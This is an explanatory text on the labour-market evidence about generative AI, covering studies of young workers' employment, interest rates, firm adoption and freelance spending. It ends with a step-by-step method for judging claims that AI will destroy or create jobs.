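In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. The risk in exposed groups began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after the release, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once they included interest rates in the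 analysis.

Unemployment claims leave out many graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Even in the months before ChatGPT's release, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to enter highly exposed jobs. Recent graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broader problem than AI. Frank and colleagues mention other possible causes, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a 2022 tax change that made employing software developers more expensive.

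The Stanford researchers had answered the interest-rate argument in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Using estimates from a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues, they found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study to argue the opposite, that monetary policy affects easily automated work most. The two readings may differ because language models can automate different work than older machines could. The estimates also cover broad occupations and don't distinguish young workers from others.

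The Stanford researchers conceded part of the argument about timing. When they compared workers within the same firms, so that a firm's overall hiring could not affect the result, the decline became significant only in 2024. They attribute at least some of the earlier fall to other causes. A start in 2024 fits AI much better than one in late 2022. However, they report in their August revision that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical method, which weakens their best evidence on timing.

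Interest rates explain the start of the slump well, but they are a poor explanation for the gap's continued growth because they peaked well before mid-2026. The ageing effect of the 2022 freeze has also ended, since anyone who was 22 in June 2022 was 26 by June 2026 and had left the group. For the gap to keep widening, exposed occupations must still be hiring relatively few young people.

Remote work is another possible explanation. *Execution and Evaluation*, by the economist Li Gan, cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, and often becomes indistinguishable from zero, once the analysis includes how easily people can do a job from home. But the Stanford researchers still find their gap after controlling for remote work.

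Evidence on junior and senior vacancies also does not settle whether AI replaces mainly beginners. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that postings for both fell roughly in parallel, and Frank and colleagues cite similar work from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. This counts against the idea, but if AI reduced the total labour firms needed, they might advertise fewer jobs at every level, and the youngest age group would still shrink most.

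### Comparing firms and workers that use AI

An exposure score doesn't show whether an employer uses AI, so studies of employers that do are a valuable check. *Execution and Evaluation* describes one by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who used the career histories of about 65 million US workers. They identified firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms, mainly because they hired less. Senior employment showed no break from its earlier trend. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment in the same data had already stopped growing relative to senior employment in mid-2022. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also be reorganizing for other reasons.

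By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of Danish workers and workplaces found that adopting AI had no measurable effect on earnings, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet's summary of the 2025 results. Workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor eliminated more jobs than others. Young people's employment did decline in Denmark, but the comparison indicated that AI wasn't the reason. Frank and colleagues report that a second round of the survey found nearly universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it, but still no effect on earnings.

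The headcount formula predicts an effect this small, because AI users saved only about 3 percent of their time. The Danish result is strong evidence against large effects from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show what happens when h is 0.5. It could also miss an effect that reaches every employer, for instance if firms without AI hire fewer people because they expect to adopt it soon.

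Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to bring exposure scores closer to actual use by building an index that combines what AI can do with what people use Claude for, and gives extra weight to automation. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and found that unemployment had not risen more among workers with many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers, but that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year.

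These findings are consistent with each other. Unemployment figures classify people by their last job, so a graduate who can't get a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. A graduate who takes a job in a shop instead doesn't count as unemployed.

### A slowdown that began before ChatGPT

Researchers need data from before 2022 to tell whether exposed occupations were already falling behind. Gan used a language model to score 19,265 O\*NET tasks by whether a person executes something, such as drafting a report, or judges whether a result is correct. The scores correlated at 0.81 with the average ratings that four people gave 200 of the tasks. Gan then compared white-collar occupations by how much of their work is execution.

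Occupations whose execution share was 10 percentage points higher grew more slowly in every period:

| Period | Slower employment growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 percent |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 percent |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 percent |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 percent |

Gan finds no significant change in the last row's pattern after 2022, although the data were sufficient to detect only a large one. A study that began in 2022 could easily have attributed the pattern to generative AI. Most of it comes from differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support and health care. Over the six years to 2025, the occupations with more execution grew about 7 percent less overall, but only about 1.4 percent less than others in the same family, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

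Average pay moved in the opposite direction, rising about 1 percent more over those six years in the occupations with the extra execution work. Employers may have wanted the remaining workers more, or the lowest-paid workers may have left first.

Gan also compared the same occupation across industries and found only weak evidence that execution-heavy jobs shrank more where firms had adopted AI early. On one measure of adoption, these jobs shrank more in 2022–2025, but the estimate for 2016–2019 was about as large, though less certain. Industries that used AI early also used more specialized software of other kinds, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to AI.

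### What firms spend on freelancers and AI

A firm's spending records can show whether it bought AI instead of labour, which employment records can't. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, the business payments company that employs him, to follow firms that were paying for freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending had fallen from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms had stopped using the marketplaces.

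Stevens then compared firms by how much they had depended on freelancers. Firms that had sent at least three-quarters of their spending to freelance marketplaces spent about 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. Firms that had sent between half and three-quarters spent 30 cents more. Stevens expects the true value to lie between these two figures.

If AI did all the work the freelancers used to do, its cost relative to the labour it replaced (m in the cost formula) would be between 0.03 and 0.3. That assumption is doubtful. A firm that spends 75% of its budget on freelancers in one quarter may be in the middle of a large project, after which its spending would fall with or without AI. Some firms may have dropped the work or hired employees to do it. The bills also leave out spending on AI from Google and Microsoft and the salaries of staff who set up the systems.

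Most AI spending did not go toward replacing these freelancers, since AI's share of spending rose by 2.85 percentage points, more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. Stevens cautions that the results describe substitution within firms, not total employment.

### How a test can mislead

Freelancers are easy to overlook because they don't appear on a client's payroll. If a company stops using 50 freelance illustrators but keeps its two staff designers, its payroll shows no change in employment. If a company dismisses ten employees and hires them back as freelancers, its payroll shows a loss of ten jobs, although the same people do the same work.

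Job titles cause similar errors. When a firm renames its programmers "AI engineers", the count of programmers falls even if no one loses a job. Gan's data for 2022–2024 include 51 white-collar occupations that had no figures for 2019. Many of these, including data scientists, were existing jobs that had been given new statistical categories. When all 51 were included, the estimated disadvantage of occupations in which AI can do more of the work shrank by about a fifth.

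A researcher who watches for layoffs may also notice a decline too late. Suppose 15 percent of an occupation's workers leave every year to retire or change careers. If employers stop replacing them, the occupation shrinks by 20 percent in about 16 months without any layoffs. Vacancies would fall almost at once, and new hires soon afterwards.

Sales can lag behind layoffs, so a test done too early can exaggerate job losses. At the claims office, with half of the work automated and an elasticity of 3, employment eventually rises by 19 percent. But if cases have grown by only 10 percent after the first year and the office has already adjusted its staff, it employs 55 people, down from 100, and a study at that point would show a 45 percent loss.

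The price of the technology can have the same effect. At the claims office with half the work automated, for example, employment would rise from 75 people to 119 as the price of the software fell from half the cost of the labour it replaces to nothing. Mouton (2025), in *Partial Job Automation*, models jobs made up of several tasks and finds that automation both displaces workers and makes them more productive. Job losses and wage inequality grow at first, then ease as machines get cheaper. Fitted to past use of personal computers, the model explained occupations' employment and wages better than models in which machines replace whole jobs.

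AI can also change so much during a study that the results describe a technology people no longer use. Frank and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50 percent reliability has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it grew sixteenfold in the year between the end of their unemployment data and the October 2026 version of their paper. Finding no job losses up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that there will be none in 2027. Observed job losses could also be a poor guide to later ones if better AI increases sales or takes over different tasks.

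Companies' own explanations for layoffs are little help in testing these forecasts. Brookings points out that blaming AI makes a chief executive look better than admitting to overhiring during the pandemic. It also warns that measures of exposure to AI often differ from measures of its use. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it.

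A study of one occupation can't count the jobs that AI creates in others. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created a million US jobs.

### How to judge a published claim

The following steps work for most claims that AI will destroy or create jobs in an occupation.

1. **Find out what the number measures.** It could be a share of tasks, a share of working time, an exposure score or a number of jobs. If it is a gap between two groups, look for the change in each.
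2. **Estimate human time per unit.** Convert the share of tasks into a share of time, then add checking and any extra attention to the remaining work.
3. **Estimate the change in sales.** This depends on the job's share of the product's cost, the price of the AI, how much of the saving reaches buyers and how strongly they respond. Compare the likely elasticity with the break-even value.
4. **Ask who will do the remaining tasks.** Employers may split the job, give what is left to cheaper workers or automate that too.
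5. **If the claim is about the past, look for other causes.** Check whether the trend began before people used AI, and whether it is stronger at firms that use AI more.
6. **Look beyond layoffs.** Vacancies, hiring by age, hours, freelance work and new job titles can all change first.
7. **Ask for a date and a result that would prove the claim wrong.** Then check it against data that researchers keep up to date, such as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*.

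An invented headline, "AI will eliminate 60 percent of claims handlers' jobs within three years", is based on a report that AI can do 60 percent of the tasks on a list. Handlers say those tasks fill half of their time and that checking the results would take a tenth of their current time, so h, the share of handler time still needed per case, is 0.6. If handlers are half the cost of a case, the software is free and clients get the whole saving, the price falls by 20 percent. With a price elasticity of demand of 1, 75 of every 100 handlers keep their jobs, and with an elasticity of 2, 94 do. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.3.

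This gives a forecast of 6 to 25 percent fewer jobs, as long as software doesn't take over the remaining tasks and the elasticity is between 1 and 2. It also implies that each handler should be closing about two-thirds more cases after three years. If that hasn't happened, the estimate of the time saved was wrong, regardless of how many handlers there are.
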